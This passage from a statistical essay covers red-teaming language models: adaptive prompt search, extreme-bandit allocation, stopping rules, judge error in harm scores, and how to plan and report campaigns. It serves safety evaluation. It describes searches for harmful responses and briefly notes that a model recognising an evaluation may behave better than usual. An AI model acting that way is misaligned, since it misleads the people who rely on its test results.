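If each score is sub-Gaussian with the same μ and σ given the earlier results, averaging over those results shows that it is also sub-Gaussian in the ordinary sense. The bound μ + σ√(2 log n) still holds because the maximal inequality doesn't require independence. For example, a team that switches templates after every failure gains nothing from adapting if the templates are equally dangerous.

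Adaptive search breaks the condition when it raises the mean. Let μᵢ be the mean of attempt i given the earlier results. If the deviations from these means still have variance proxy σ² given the past, then

E[Mₙ] ≤ E[max μᵢ] + σ√(2 log n).

Random variation across n attempts still adds at most σ√(2 log n). Any faster growth must come from max μᵢ, which means the team has found prompts that are more dangerous on average than those it started with. Correlation between fixed attempts can't cause this faster growth, because it doesn't change any attempt's distribution.

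### A search over ten parts

Suppose a prompt has ten parts that a team can change separately, and each part adds an independent standard normal amount to the harm score. The score of a random prompt then has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16. If the team tries 100 complete, independent random prompts, the expected maximum score is 3.16 × 2.51, or 7.9.

A searcher can get a higher score from 100 attempts by using earlier results than by drawing independently. In the first round, the searcher tries ten versions of the first part, leaves the other nine parts alone and keeps the version with the highest score. Each later round does the same for the next part. After ten rounds, every part is the best of ten and adds 1.54 on average, so the expected score is 15.4. Independent draws would need about a million attempts to match that score.

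By the last round, each of nine parts is already the best of ten tries. The final ten attempts therefore have a mean of 13.9 and a standard deviation of 1, so luck in that round adds only 1.5 units.

With a larger budget, the searcher can try more versions of each part.

| Attempts | Score after the search | Expected maximum, independent draws | Independent draws needed to match the search |
|---|---|---|---|
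| 100 | 15.4 | 7.9 | 1 million |
| 200 | 18.7 | 8.7 | 320 million |
| 1,000 | 25.1 | 10.3 | 500 trillion |

If the searcher has only ten parts to improve, the score still grows like √(log n) in the long run, but with a constant √10 times as large as for independent draws. If the searcher could always find a new part to work on, every ten attempts would add 1.54 units, and the score would grow in proportion to n. How fast the score grows in an adaptive campaign therefore depends on how much the prompts can be improved.

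The example favors the searcher because its parts don't interact and its scores contain no judge errors, which would mislead a searcher who selects the highest scores. At the opposite extreme, similar prompts have unrelated scores, so searching is no better than sampling at random. Real models probably lie in between. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, which would make a gradual search harder. But there must be some structure to exploit, because Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, found that adaptive audits detected weaknesses far more often than audits planned in advance.

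The number of attempts a search needs to find a harm does not show how often that harm would occur in ordinary use. In the example, only one random prompt in about 1.8 million scores 15.4 or more, yet the search typically reaches that score in 100 attempts. Jones and colleagues warn that optimisation can find behaviours too rare ever to matter in deployment. It can also miss behaviours if it searches the wrong kinds of prompt or gets stuck before it reaches the worst one.

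The number of independent trials needed to find a harm of probability p is proportional to 1/p. Kaur asks, but does not answer, whether adaptive methods can do better when harms are rare. In the ten-part example they do much better, because the number of attempts grows roughly like the tenth root of 1/p. Whether real models allow anything similar is an empirical question.

### Counting the prompts a search could reach

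A union bound can cover an adaptive campaign if it includes every prompt that the team might have tried. Suppose the team learns one yes-or-no fact from each attempt, such as whether the score beat the previous best, and follows a fixed rule for choosing the next prompt. The first prompt is certain, the second is one of two and the third is one of four. The whole campaign draws on about 2ⁿ possible prompts. If each of them has mean μ and variance proxy σ² before anyone has seen a result, applying the maximal inequality to all 2ⁿ gives

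E[Mₙ] ≤ μ + σ√(2 log 2ⁿ) ≈ μ + 1.18σ√n.

For 100 attempts, this bound is 11.8σ above the mean, compared with 3.0σ for a fixed list.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, generalize the maximal inequality to any rule for choosing which of many sub-Gaussian quantities to report. On average, the reported value exceeds the chosen quantity's mean by at most σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information between the choice and the quantities. Mutual information measures how strongly the choice depends on the quantities' chance variation. Picking the largest of m quantities gives I ≤ log m, which recovers the maximal inequality. If the choice is based on n yes-or-no answers, then I ≤ n log 2, so the bound grows like √n.

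The bound on the final score depends on the number of rounds as well as the number of attempts. If the team makes m attempts per round and keeps the best one each time, r rounds can end in mʳ different ways, and the bound is σ√(2r log m) above the mean. For ten rounds of ten attempts, this is 6.8σ, or 21.5 units in the ten-part example, where σ is 3.16. The search reaches 15.4, which is the highest score among all ten billion combinations of the versions it tried. The bound is higher because those combinations share parts, so their scores are correlated. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives a guarantee of the same form for an analyst who asks k questions of one data set in at most r rounds, with an error proportional to √(r log k).

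Real searches usually have less scope than 2ⁿ suggests, partly because different results often lead to similar prompts and partly because memory is limited. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) studies an analyst who asks t questions of one data set, each possibly based on earlier answers. The error grows like √(log t) for questions fixed in advance, while the simplest error guarantee for adaptive questions grows like √t. But if the analyst forgets old answers at a constant rate, or gives new ones steadily less weight, some methods of answering give an error that again depends on t only through its logarithm. Some common optimisation methods, including gradient descent in various settings, fit these descriptions. By analogy, an automated attacker that uses only its last few results may stay far below the √n bound.

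A searcher learns little from each attempt when harms are rare. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a yes-or-no result carries at most 0.056 nats of information, compared with 0.69 nats for an even chance. For 100 attempts, this lowers Russo and Zou's bound from 11.8σ to 3.3σ, close to the figure for a fixed list.

If a red team uses only yes-or-no harm judgments, adapting to them can't improve its chance of finding a first success. Every judgment before the first success is "no", so a fixed rule for choosing the next prompt always produces the same sequence, which the team could have written down in advance. To benefit from adapting, the team needs graded scores or has to learn something from the text of the failed responses.

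### Dividing attempts between sources

In a simpler kind of adaptation, a team with several templates or attacking models uses early results only to decide how many more attempts to give each one. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after slot machines, and call each template or model an arm. Ordinary bandit methods maximise the sum of the scores and so favour the arm with the highest mean, whereas extreme-bandit methods maximise the largest score.

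Maximizing the average score can conflict with finding the highest score. Suppose source A gives normally distributed scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and source B gives normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. An ordinary bandit method would settle on A because its mean is higher. In 1,000 attempts, though, the expected maximum is 4.2 for A and 6.5 for B.

In *Extreme bandits* (2026, first published in 2014), Carpentier and Valko measure a method by its extreme regret, which is the expected maximum from sampling only the best source minus the expected maximum that the method achieves. Their algorithm, ExtremeHunter, first samples every source a minimum number of times and estimates the shape and scale of its tail. It then computes an optimistic estimate of the largest score each source could produce over the whole campaign, and samples the source with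 the highest estimate. The allowance for uncertainty shrinks as a source accumulates scores, so a poor source eventually no longer has the highest estimate.

Carpentier and Valko prove that the regret becomes a negligible fraction of the best source's expected maximum as the campaign grows. The proof requires tails close to a power law with a finite mean. The algorithm also requires a limit on how slowly the tails approach that law, which can't be estimated from the data. *Max K-armed bandit* (2017) sharpens the analysis and shows that the problem partly reduces to an ordinary bandit problem. Neither guarantee covers normally distributed scores or toxicity scores on the logit scale, which have light tails.

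*Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann, 2022) makes the weaker assumption that one source dominates. Above some score, that source's tail probability must exceed every other source's by at least a constant factor greater than 1, as B's does in the example. Comparing the single highest score from each source is unreliable, so the paper divides each source's scores into batches, takes the maximum of each batch and compares a quantile of those maxima, such as the median. The probability of choosing the wrong source then falls exponentially with the number of batches. The paper's simplest algorithm samples all sources equally and then commits to the apparent winner. Its regret shrinks to zero as the budget grows, for normal tails as well as heavier ones.

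This exploration takes many attempts relative to the budget of an ordinary campaign. Baudry and colleagues recommend (log T)² batches of log T scores per source for a budget of T attempts, which is about 780 attempts per source when T is 10,000. With ten sources, exploration would use 78% of the budget. In a campaign of 1,000 attempts, exploring ten sources would be impossible because it would take about 3,300.

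Without assumptions about the tails, no method is guaranteed to match the best source. Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2015), in *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*, prove that for any method there are K sources for which it sometimes needs about K times as many attempts as the best source alone. Rotating through the sources never takes more than K times as many, so no method improves on rotation in the worst case. This is because the best source can depend on the length of the campaign. One template may produce the worst response in a thousand attempts and another the worst in a million, and a team can't tell from a short campaign's scores which template will matter in a longer one.

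Sticking to one source is not always best either. In an example adapted from Nishihara and colleagues, one source always scores 0.5, while another scores 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. With two attempts, the expected maximum is 0.5 if both use the first source, 0.44 if both use the second, and 0.625 if each source is used once.

On a harm scale with an upper limit, vanishing regret is a trivial guarantee, because any method that keeps returning to every source eventually reaches the top score available, as Nishihara and colleagues and *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (2021) point out. *Put CASH on Bandits* (2025), which is about choosing machine-learning algorithms, gives a more useful bound for finite campaigns: the regret is at most the top of the scale times the share of attempts that go to inferior sources. On a scale from 0 to 1, a team that uses 10% of its attempts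 on inferior sources loses at most 0.1 from the expected maximum. But if the best source scores 1 only once in 10,000 attempts and 0 otherwise, the bound is uninformative for a campaign of 1,000 attempts, because the expected maximum is only 0.095 and the team could not lose more than that anyway.

When the sources are sub-Gaussian, reallocating attempts among them based on earlier results can't by itself make the expected maximum score grow faster than the square root of log n. Whatever the earlier results, the next score comes from one of the same K distributions, so the maximal inequality still holds with the largest mean and the largest variance proxy among them.

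### Stopping at the first success

Teams also use results to decide when to stop, and many campaigns end as soon as an attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and a team stops at the first score above some level, its worst score is a random draw from the scores above that level. A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts can therefore produce the same worst score as one that fails once in ten. The team can estimate how often the model fails from the number of attempts, T.

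The obvious estimate of the success rate, 1/T, is too high on average. If the true rate is 1%, the average of 1/T is 4.7%, because campaigns that succeed early give very large values. A team that continues to the fifth success can use 4/(T − 1), where T is now the number of attempts needed for five successes, and this estimate is correct on average. After a single success, an interval is less misleading than a single estimate. If the first success comes at attempt 100, the 95% interval runs from about one in 4,000 to one in 27. These calculations assume the chance of success stays the same. If the team was improving its prompts between attempts, it can report that the harm is possible and how many attempts its procedure took, but not a harm rate.

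Stopping as soon as the results look good is riskier. Suppose a team plans to announce that the harm rate is below 1% once the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit falls below that value. It can make the announcement after 299 attempts with no harmful response, 473 with one or 628 with two. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance of a false announcement is 5.0% by attempt 299, 7.6% by attempt 473 and 9.3% by attempt 628, and it keeps rising as testing continues. Zhou and colleagues note that someone who checks an ordinary p-value after every observation is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

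Anytime-valid inference allows a team to stop testing whenever it likes. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains the method as betting against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it. The running total of the winnings is called an e-process. If the hypothesis is true, a bettor who starts with 1 unit has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

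For example, a team can test the hypothesis that every attempt has at least a 1% chance of a harmful response, whatever happened earlier. It bets on a rate of 0.1% by multiplying its stake by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, after each harmless response and by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, after each harmful one. If the hypothesis is true, the stake does not grow on average. The stake reaches 20 times its starting value after 332 attempts with no harmful response or 587 with one. These are 11% and 24% more than the fixed counts of 299 and 473, but the team can check its results after every attempt.

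If all the prompts came from one unchanging source, the team has shown, at the chosen level of confidence, that the source's harm rate is below 1%. If the team changed its prompts along the way, it has shown only that some of its attempts had less than a 1% chance of success. A poor search can easily produce that result even when the model is dangerous.

Zhou and colleagues build this asymmetry into their audits. They define a weakness as a sizeable group of inputs on which the system performs below a set standard. An auditor may stop early after finding strong evidence of one. But they prove that no anytime-valid test of the claim that the search will find no weakness within its budget is useful before the budget runs out. Until then, the chance of correctly passing a system can be no higher than the permitted chance of wrongly passing one, because a search that learns from its results might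 succeed on the next attempt. Even a pass at the end shows that the system is robust only if the search would eventually find any weakness that exists.

Adaptive campaigns that look for general patterns, instead of single harmful responses, can report patterns that are false. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested automated searches that reported patterns without statistical tests. The tasks were harmless, such as finding when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. On average, between about 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. They then reserved half of each budget for testing the proposed patterns on fresh queries, and kept only those with strong enough evidence from an e-value test. This reduced the false share to around the 10% target but lost 36% of the true discoveries.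 Their method, DISCO, found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same guarantee. In DISCO's basic form, the program that chooses the next hypothesis receives only a coarse summary of the evidence and never the model's outputs, which limits how far it can pursue chance results.

### The whole campaign as one trial

Kaur counts 100 attempts by one expert, each based on the last, as a single trial. A second trial requires restarting the procedure with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first. Treating the 100 attempts as independent would overstate the sample size by a factor of 100.

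Counting attempts is still legitimate if a team can show that each attempt has at least probability p of succeeding against an unsafe model, even after all earlier attempts have failed. The chance that all n attempts fail against such a model is then at most (1 − p)ⁿ. A red-teamer who has run out of ideas can't show that further attempts have that chance of success.

The value of an unsuccessful campaign depends on two probabilities. Let q₁ be the probability that the whole procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptably safe one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

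[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, a single failed campaign cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to do the same when the two harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. A longer or more skilful campaign raises q₁, which makes a failure stronger evidence without counting each attempt separately.

A high success rate against unsafe models is not enough to make a procedure informative. If q₁ is 0.9 but q₀ is 0.85, five failed campaigns cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of only 7.6, which is less than one failure of the more discriminating procedure would cut them. A success would raise the odds by just 6%. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, neither outcome is evidence about whether the model is unsafe. These values are illustrations, not measurements of real procedures.

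To measure q₁, Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. The team runs the full procedure against it and records how often the procedure succeeds. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate. Measuring q₁ well takes many runs. Ten successes in ten control campaigns show with 95% confidence only that q₁ is at least 0.74. If q₀ is 0.1, that guarantees only that the odds fall by a factor of 3.5, not nine. Showing that q₁ is at least 0.9 with the same confidence takes 29 successes in a row.

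Measuring q₀ is harder, because the team needs a model it already knows is acceptably safe. An upper limit on q₀ is enough for a cautious calculation, since a higher q₀ makes a failed campaign weaker evidence. If the model under test recognises an evaluation and behaves better than usual, the procedure's true chance of success against it is lower than the control suggests, and a failed campaign is weaker evidence than the formula gives.

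## How much of the worst score is judge error?

A judge that scores thousands of responses will overrate some and underrate others. These errors partly cancel when the scores are averaged. A maximum keeps only the highest score, which a response is more likely to receive if the judge overrated it.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, describe the same effect in decision-making. If an analyst's estimates of several options are each right on average, and the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85 because of error alone.

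### The response ranked worst

Suppose the judge reports Y = X + J for each response, where X is the true harm score and J is the judge's error. Let X and J be independent normal variables, X with mean μ and variance σ_X², and J with mean 0 and variance σ_J². To find how much of a high reported score is real, split the true excess into a multiple of the reported excess and a remainder R:

X − μ = k(Y − μ) + R.

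The covariance of X and Y is σ_X², and the variance of Y is σ_X² + σ_J². The remainder is therefore uncorrelated with Y when

k = σ_X² / (σ_X² + σ_J²).

R and the reported score are jointly normal and uncorrelated, so they are independent, and R averages zero whatever the judge reported. The true score behind a reported score y therefore averages μ + k(y − μ), where k is the average share of the excess over μ that comes from the true score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies the effects of optimising a model against an imperfect score, gives the same formula.

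The next table applies it to 1,000 independent attempts, with scores in true standard deviations above the mean. The true maximum is 3.24 in every row.

| Judge noise, σ_J/σ_X | Reported maximum | True score of that response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

With equal variances, the reported maximum is about 4.6, but that response's true score is about 2.3. The judge overstates the worst score, and the response it scores highest is usually not the most harmful one. More attempts don't help, because k does not depend on n. With a million attempts, the reported maximum is 6.9 and that response's true score is 3.4.

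*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post named after Smith and Winkler's paper, notes that they correct their estimates with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In this example, the correction amounts to multiplying the reported excess by k. It works only if the assumptions about the errors are right.

Judge error is not independent of true harm if the judge exaggerates more when a response really is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that this positive correlation increases error's share of the reported score when true scores vary more than errors do. If the standard deviation of the errors, σ_J, is half that of the true scores, σ_X, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 lowers the true share from 80% to 71%.

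Heavy-tailed errors are much worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the errors have a heavy tail and the true scores a sufficiently lighter one, selecting for extremely high reported scores gives responses whose true scores are only average. A rare glitch can do the same in an ordinary campaign. Suppose a judge is exact except that it adds 10 to the score of one response in 1,000, chosen at random. Its errors have a standard deviation of 0.32, so with σ_X = 1 the normal formula gives a true share of 91%. But 63% of campaigns of 1,000 attempts contain a glitch, and in those campaigns the response ranked worst usually has a true score close to average.

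### An upper limit on the inflation

The maximal inequality, which can't supply a sample size, is useful here. The largest of the sums Xᵢ + Jᵢ is never more than the largest Xᵢ plus the largest Jᵢ. If every error has mean zero and variance proxy σ_J², then

E[max Yᵢ] ≤ E[max Xᵢ] + σ_J√(2 log n).

Judge noise therefore inflates the reported maximum by at most σ_J√(2 log n) on average. This holds for any distribution of true scores, even if the errors depend on those scores or on one another. For 1,000 attempts the limit is 3.72σ_J, while the inflation in the equal-variance example is 1.34σ_J. Slow growth helps here, since a million attempts raise the limit only to 5.26σ_J.

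The union bound shows that, with a probability of at least 95%, no judge error in a single campaign of 1,000 attempts exceeds 4.45σ_J. If σ_J is 1 and the top response scores 8 above the mean, the team can conclude that the response's true score is at least 3.55 above the mean. This method will be wrong in at most 5% of campaigns.

A sample of judge errors, like a sample of harm scores, can badly understate the variance proxy. In the glitch example, σ_J is 2.7, so the inequality allows an inflation of 10, but people who rescored 100 random responses would have a 90% chance of seeing no glitch.

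For a judge, the bound from Russo and Zou limits the average overrating of the selected response to

σ_J√(2I),

where the mutual information I now measures how strongly the choice of response depends on the judge's errors. Each error must have mean zero and variance proxy σ_J², but the errors needn't be independent. A judge that overrates responses in general adds its average error to the limit.

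When the choice hardly depends on the errors, I is far below log n. Suppose one response is truly 6σ_J more harmful than 999 others that are all alike, and the errors are independent and normal. That response gets the highest score about 99% of the time, and the limit falls from 3.72σ_J to about 0.5σ_J. A judge's errors therefore inflate the worst score most when many responses are about equally harmful. Reporting the average of the top ten scores instead of the maximum helps only a little, because the limit is still 3.03σ_J. The selection bias disappears if the team selects a response with one set of scores and then estimates its harm with new scores whose errors are independent of that choice, because I is then zero.

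### False alarms from a yes-or-no judge

A yes-or-no judge has two error rates. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags. If a fraction α of responses is harmful, the expected share of flagged responses, as Chouldechova and colleagues write it, is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

With an FPR of 1%, false alarms add at most one percentage point to this share, but they add far more to the chance of at least one flag. If the judge's errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 300 harmless responses is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

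To keep that probability below 5%, the FPR must be below about one in 5,800 for 300 responses and one in 195,000 for 10,000. Confirming the second figure with 95% confidence would take about 584,000 harmless responses with no false alarms.

The judge's error rates also differ between models, which can distort comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge raises more false alarms on the first model and misses more harm on the second.

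### What people found when they checked

Biroli audited two judges, Granite Guardian and a classifier built for the HarmBench benchmark, by labelling 500 responses by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. The responses came from the four million produced in the 10,000-variant run on Qwen2.5-3B. Biroli counted a response as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, even in a degraded form, and left out 37 unclear cases.

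| Verdict | Responses in the run | Harmful among those labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges flag | 5,092 | 84 of 96 |
| Only Granite flags, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 |
| Only Granite flags, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 |
| Only HarmBench flags | 6,118 | 61 of 84 |
| Neither flags | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 |

After weighting each group by its size, Biroli estimates that 14% of Granite's flags were harmful (95% interval 9% to 23%), compared with 79% of HarmBench's (70% to 86%). On the 20 hardest requests, Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of responses. That makes roughly 140 false alarms per request in 10,000 attempts, so every one of these requests would count as a success even if the model had never complied. (This is the false minimum success rate that can bend Biroli's scaling curves.)

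*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar problem with the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge, which Angell and colleagues also used. People labelled 6,642 responses that the judge had flagged, from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack, and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The share may be different for Angell and colleagues, who used no attacks and mostly different models, but this result adds to the doubt about their counts of requests flagged at least once in 10,000 samples.

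The same paper tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and their accuracy was close to chance. The subset contained only responses that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals. The result therefore doesn't measure the judges' accuracy on all responses, but it is relevant to a worst score because the flagged responses are the ones that matter there.

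A larger share of a judge's flags is correct when harmful responses are common. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts checked 270 responses, about 195 of them harmful, and found that 94.4% of the judge's flags were correct. The reported figures imply that the judge caught 87% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about ten of the 75 harmless ones, or 13%. At the same error rates, only about 6% of flags would be correct in a campaign where 1% of responses are harmful.

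### Harms that the judge misses

Missed harms lower the maximum. If a judge flags each harmful response independently with probability TPR, a harm that occurs with probability p is flagged with probability TPR × p. With a TPR of 30%, it takes 998 attempts to have a 95% chance of flagging at least one instance of a harm that occurs in 1% of responses, compared with 299 for a judge that misses nothing. After 1,000 attempts with no flags, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.3%.

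A TPR of 30% is plausible. Among the harmful responses that at least one of Biroli's judges flagged, HarmBench flagged 30% and Granite 85%. The true rates may be much lower, because every judge missed some harmful responses. An estimated 3% of unflagged responses were harmful, which implies about 119,000 missed harms in the whole run, compared with roughly 29,000 harmful responses that were flagged. That estimate is based on only three responses, and the interval for the harm rate runs from 1% to 9%, but even a 1% rate would mean about 38,000 missed harms.

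A judge's misses are more serious when they follow a pattern. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harms such as violence. If a judge never recognises a certain kind of bad financial advice, the worst score will not reflect it, however many attempts are made.

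### Errors that repeat

False alarms also follow patterns. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for audio-language models, people labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had missed three harmful responses and wrongly flagged 43 harmless ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal, then gave related but harmless information, such as an explanation of the danger.

Repetition makes false alarms rarer but more convincing. Suppose a judge has an FPR of 1% but flags either all the responses to a harmless prompt or none. A campaign with 20 responses to each of 15 harmless prompts then has a 14% chance of a false alarm, compared with 95% if errors were independent across responses. But when a false alarm occurs, the team sees 20 flags for the same prompt and may take them as strong confirmation.

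*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag had an independent 22% chance of being correct, 13 flags would give a 95% chance of including at least one real harm. On Biroli's hardest requests, where only 2 of 97 labelled flags were correct, reaching the same 95% would take 144 flags. The number needed depends on the request, and a team can't know that number without checking some flags by hand.

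An adaptive campaign can increase the share of the worst score that is judge error by searching for responses that the judge overrates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no clear rise in human-rated harm as several attacks optimised their prompts. This evidence is limited because it covers only responses that a judge had flagged.

### Rescoring the shortlist

A team can rescore the highest-ranked responses more carefully. In the example with equal variances, suppose people who make no errors rescore the judge's top ten of 1,000 responses. The most harmful response they find has an average true score of about 3.0, compared with 2.3 for the judge's top-ranked response and 3.24 for the true maximum. The shortlist omits the most harmful of the 1,000 about half the time, but it usually includes one that is nearly as harmful.

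A second judge with independent errors gives an unbiased score for a response that the team has already chosen. If the team rescores ten responses and reports the highest new score, it selects for errors again, and that score can be too high by up to 2.15σ_J on average. The team then needs a third set of scores for the final estimate.

Independent judges are hard to find among language models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) on choosing between pairs of responses in a safety data set. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.60. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges by the design-effect formula, and a mixed panel of six leading models and five small open-weight ones was equivalent to 3.1. These figures describe the variance of the average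 error, and Hossain and colleagues warn that they do not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

Unanimous panels can be wrong as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another, a task unrelated to harm. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. On harmful content, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests where judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels.

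Rescoring the top response with a second judge doesn't remove errors that both judges share. In the equal-variance example, the first judge overrates its top response by 2.29 on average. If the second judge's errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.6 with the first's, it overrates the same response by 0.6 times as much, or 1.38. Averaging the scores of a hundred such judges would leave the same 1.38. Human labels are probably more independent of a model's errors, but people also disagree about harm. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.69, where 1 is perfect.

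Rescoring the shortlist cannot recover a harmful response that the first judge scored as safe. To estimate how many such responses there are, people have to label a random sample of the responses that the judge passed. If they find no harm in a sample of 2,995, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the passed responses are harmful. In a run the size of Biroli's, the judge could still have missed about 3,800 harmful responses.

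## What should a campaign fix in advance and report?

Suppose a team wants a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the worst 0.1% of a model's responses to prompts from one source. It needs 2,995 independent attempts. In practice the attempts will be correlated and the judge will make mistakes, so the team has to allow for both before it starts.

### A plan for the worst 0.1%

The team's program writes prompts in families of ten rewordings, and the team assumes that outcomes within a family have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9, so as a first approximation the campaign needs about 5,700 attempts, or 570 families. This figure is cautious, because under the beta-binomial model 429 families would be enough, and 570 give a 98% chance.

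The team may need the margin because the correlation is a guess. If it is really 0.3, the chance falls to about 91.5%. A pilot can't measure the correlation among the worst 0.1% of responses directly, since 1,000 attempts contain only one such response on average. But the team can measure the correlation at a lower score that more responses reach. For normally distributed scores, this overstates the correlation among the worst responses, which is safer than understating it.

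A judge with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 57 harmless responses. If the harmful responses are exactly the worst 0.1%, the campaign will contain about six of them, so roughly nine in ten flags will be false. If two people each spend five minutes on every flag, they will need between ten and eleven hours in total. They should set aside more time because false alarms tend to come in groups.

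These numbers hold only if the judge flags every harmful response. If it flags only 80% of them, the campaign needs about 7,100 attempts for a 95% chance of flagging at least one, which raises the expected number of false alarms to 71.

The team also needs a rule for acting on the result. Kaur derives one from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O₀ be the odds, before the campaign, that the model is unsafe. Deployment is the better choice if the odds after the campaign are at most 1/L. A clean result therefore has to multiply the odds by no more than

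τ = 1/(L × O₀).

If an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as a delay and the odds start even, τ is 0.01. With an unsafe harm rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, reaching that threshold takes 9,204 independent clean attempts, or about 13,200 in families of ten under the beta-binomial model. The planned 5,700 attempts are enough to find a harmful response, but they are too few for this decision because a clean result would leave the odds at 14% of their starting value, still above the threshold.

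Kaur wants developers to publicly register their harm categories, target rates, sampling strategy and decision criteria before deciding whether to deploy, so that nobody can reinterpret the results afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, shows why the criteria matter. Anthropic's biological-risk scores rose for its November 2026 model without triggering the next threshold, and Mowshowitz objects that it was unclear what score would have.

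### Reporting a clean result

Kaur also proposes a 22-field reporting template that a developer would complete for each harm category and each model. The table shows the main fields completed for the plan, assuming that people rescore the flagged responses and find none harmful.

| Field | Entry for the worked plan |
|---|---|
| Procedure and trial unit | Fixed list of prompts; one prompt |
| Trials and harmful responses | 5,700 and 0 |
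| Responses per prompt | 1 |
| Correlation and effective sample size | 0.1 within families of ten (assumed); 3,000 |
| Exact 95% upper limit on the harm rate | 0.053% |
| Upper limit adjusted for families | 0.075% |
| Harm rates compared | 0.1% and 0.05% |
| Likelihood ratio required and achieved | 0.01 and 0.14 |
| Claim supported | Fewer than 0.1% of responses to prompts from this source are harmful |
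| Similarity to deployment, other wordings, new kinds of attack | Not tested |

The Clopper–Pearson formula applies to a whole number of independent trials, so Kaur calculates one upper limit from the actual count of 5,700, not the effective sample size, and a second from a model of the families. Both limits are too low if the judge missed any harm, so the report should also give the results of a human check on a random sample of unflagged responses.

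If people had confirmed three harmful responses, the team would report a rate of 0.053%, with a two-sided exact interval from 0.011% to 0.15% before any adjustment for families.

For some harms, the rate that matters may be too low for any affordable campaign to provide the required evidence. Kaur recommends that developers say so in the template and name the other evidence they rely on.

### If the target is a larger deployment

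The clean result puts an upper bound on a high quantile of the harm scores, but it doesn't exclude a harm rate of 0.075%. At that rate, a deployment of 10 million prompts from the same source would produce about 7,500 harmful responses.

To forecast the most dangerous prompt in that deployment, the team has to measure elicitation probabilities. With 100 responses per prompt, 5,700 attempts would cover only 57 prompts. A more useful design might draw 1,000 prompts independently and take 500 importance samples for each, for a total of 500,000 responses. This design would require access to the model's weights.

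The team should decide in advance what tail shape it will assume and how many of the top scores it will fit. It can then test the method by using 100 of the prompts to predict the worst of the other 900. Even if that test succeeds, forecasting from 1,000 prompts to 10 million means extrapolating ten-thousandfold, while Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts over at most a 900-fold range. The team should report forecasts for at least two tail shapes, since the two in the earlier worked forecast differed by almost a factor of two at one prompt in 10 million.

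### If the campaign is adaptive

If red-teamers use each result to choose the next prompt, 5,700 attempts in one run are a single trial. The team could instead run 57 campaigns of 100 attempts, each restarted independently. If all 57 fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a 100-attempt campaign succeeds against this model is 5.1%. This limit can't be converted into a harm rate per response.

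With ten campaigns of 570 attempts, the limit would be 26%, but each campaign would be a harder test of the model. The team has to choose the length of each campaign before it starts testing, decide what an attacker may remember after a restart, and run the same procedure against a positive control.

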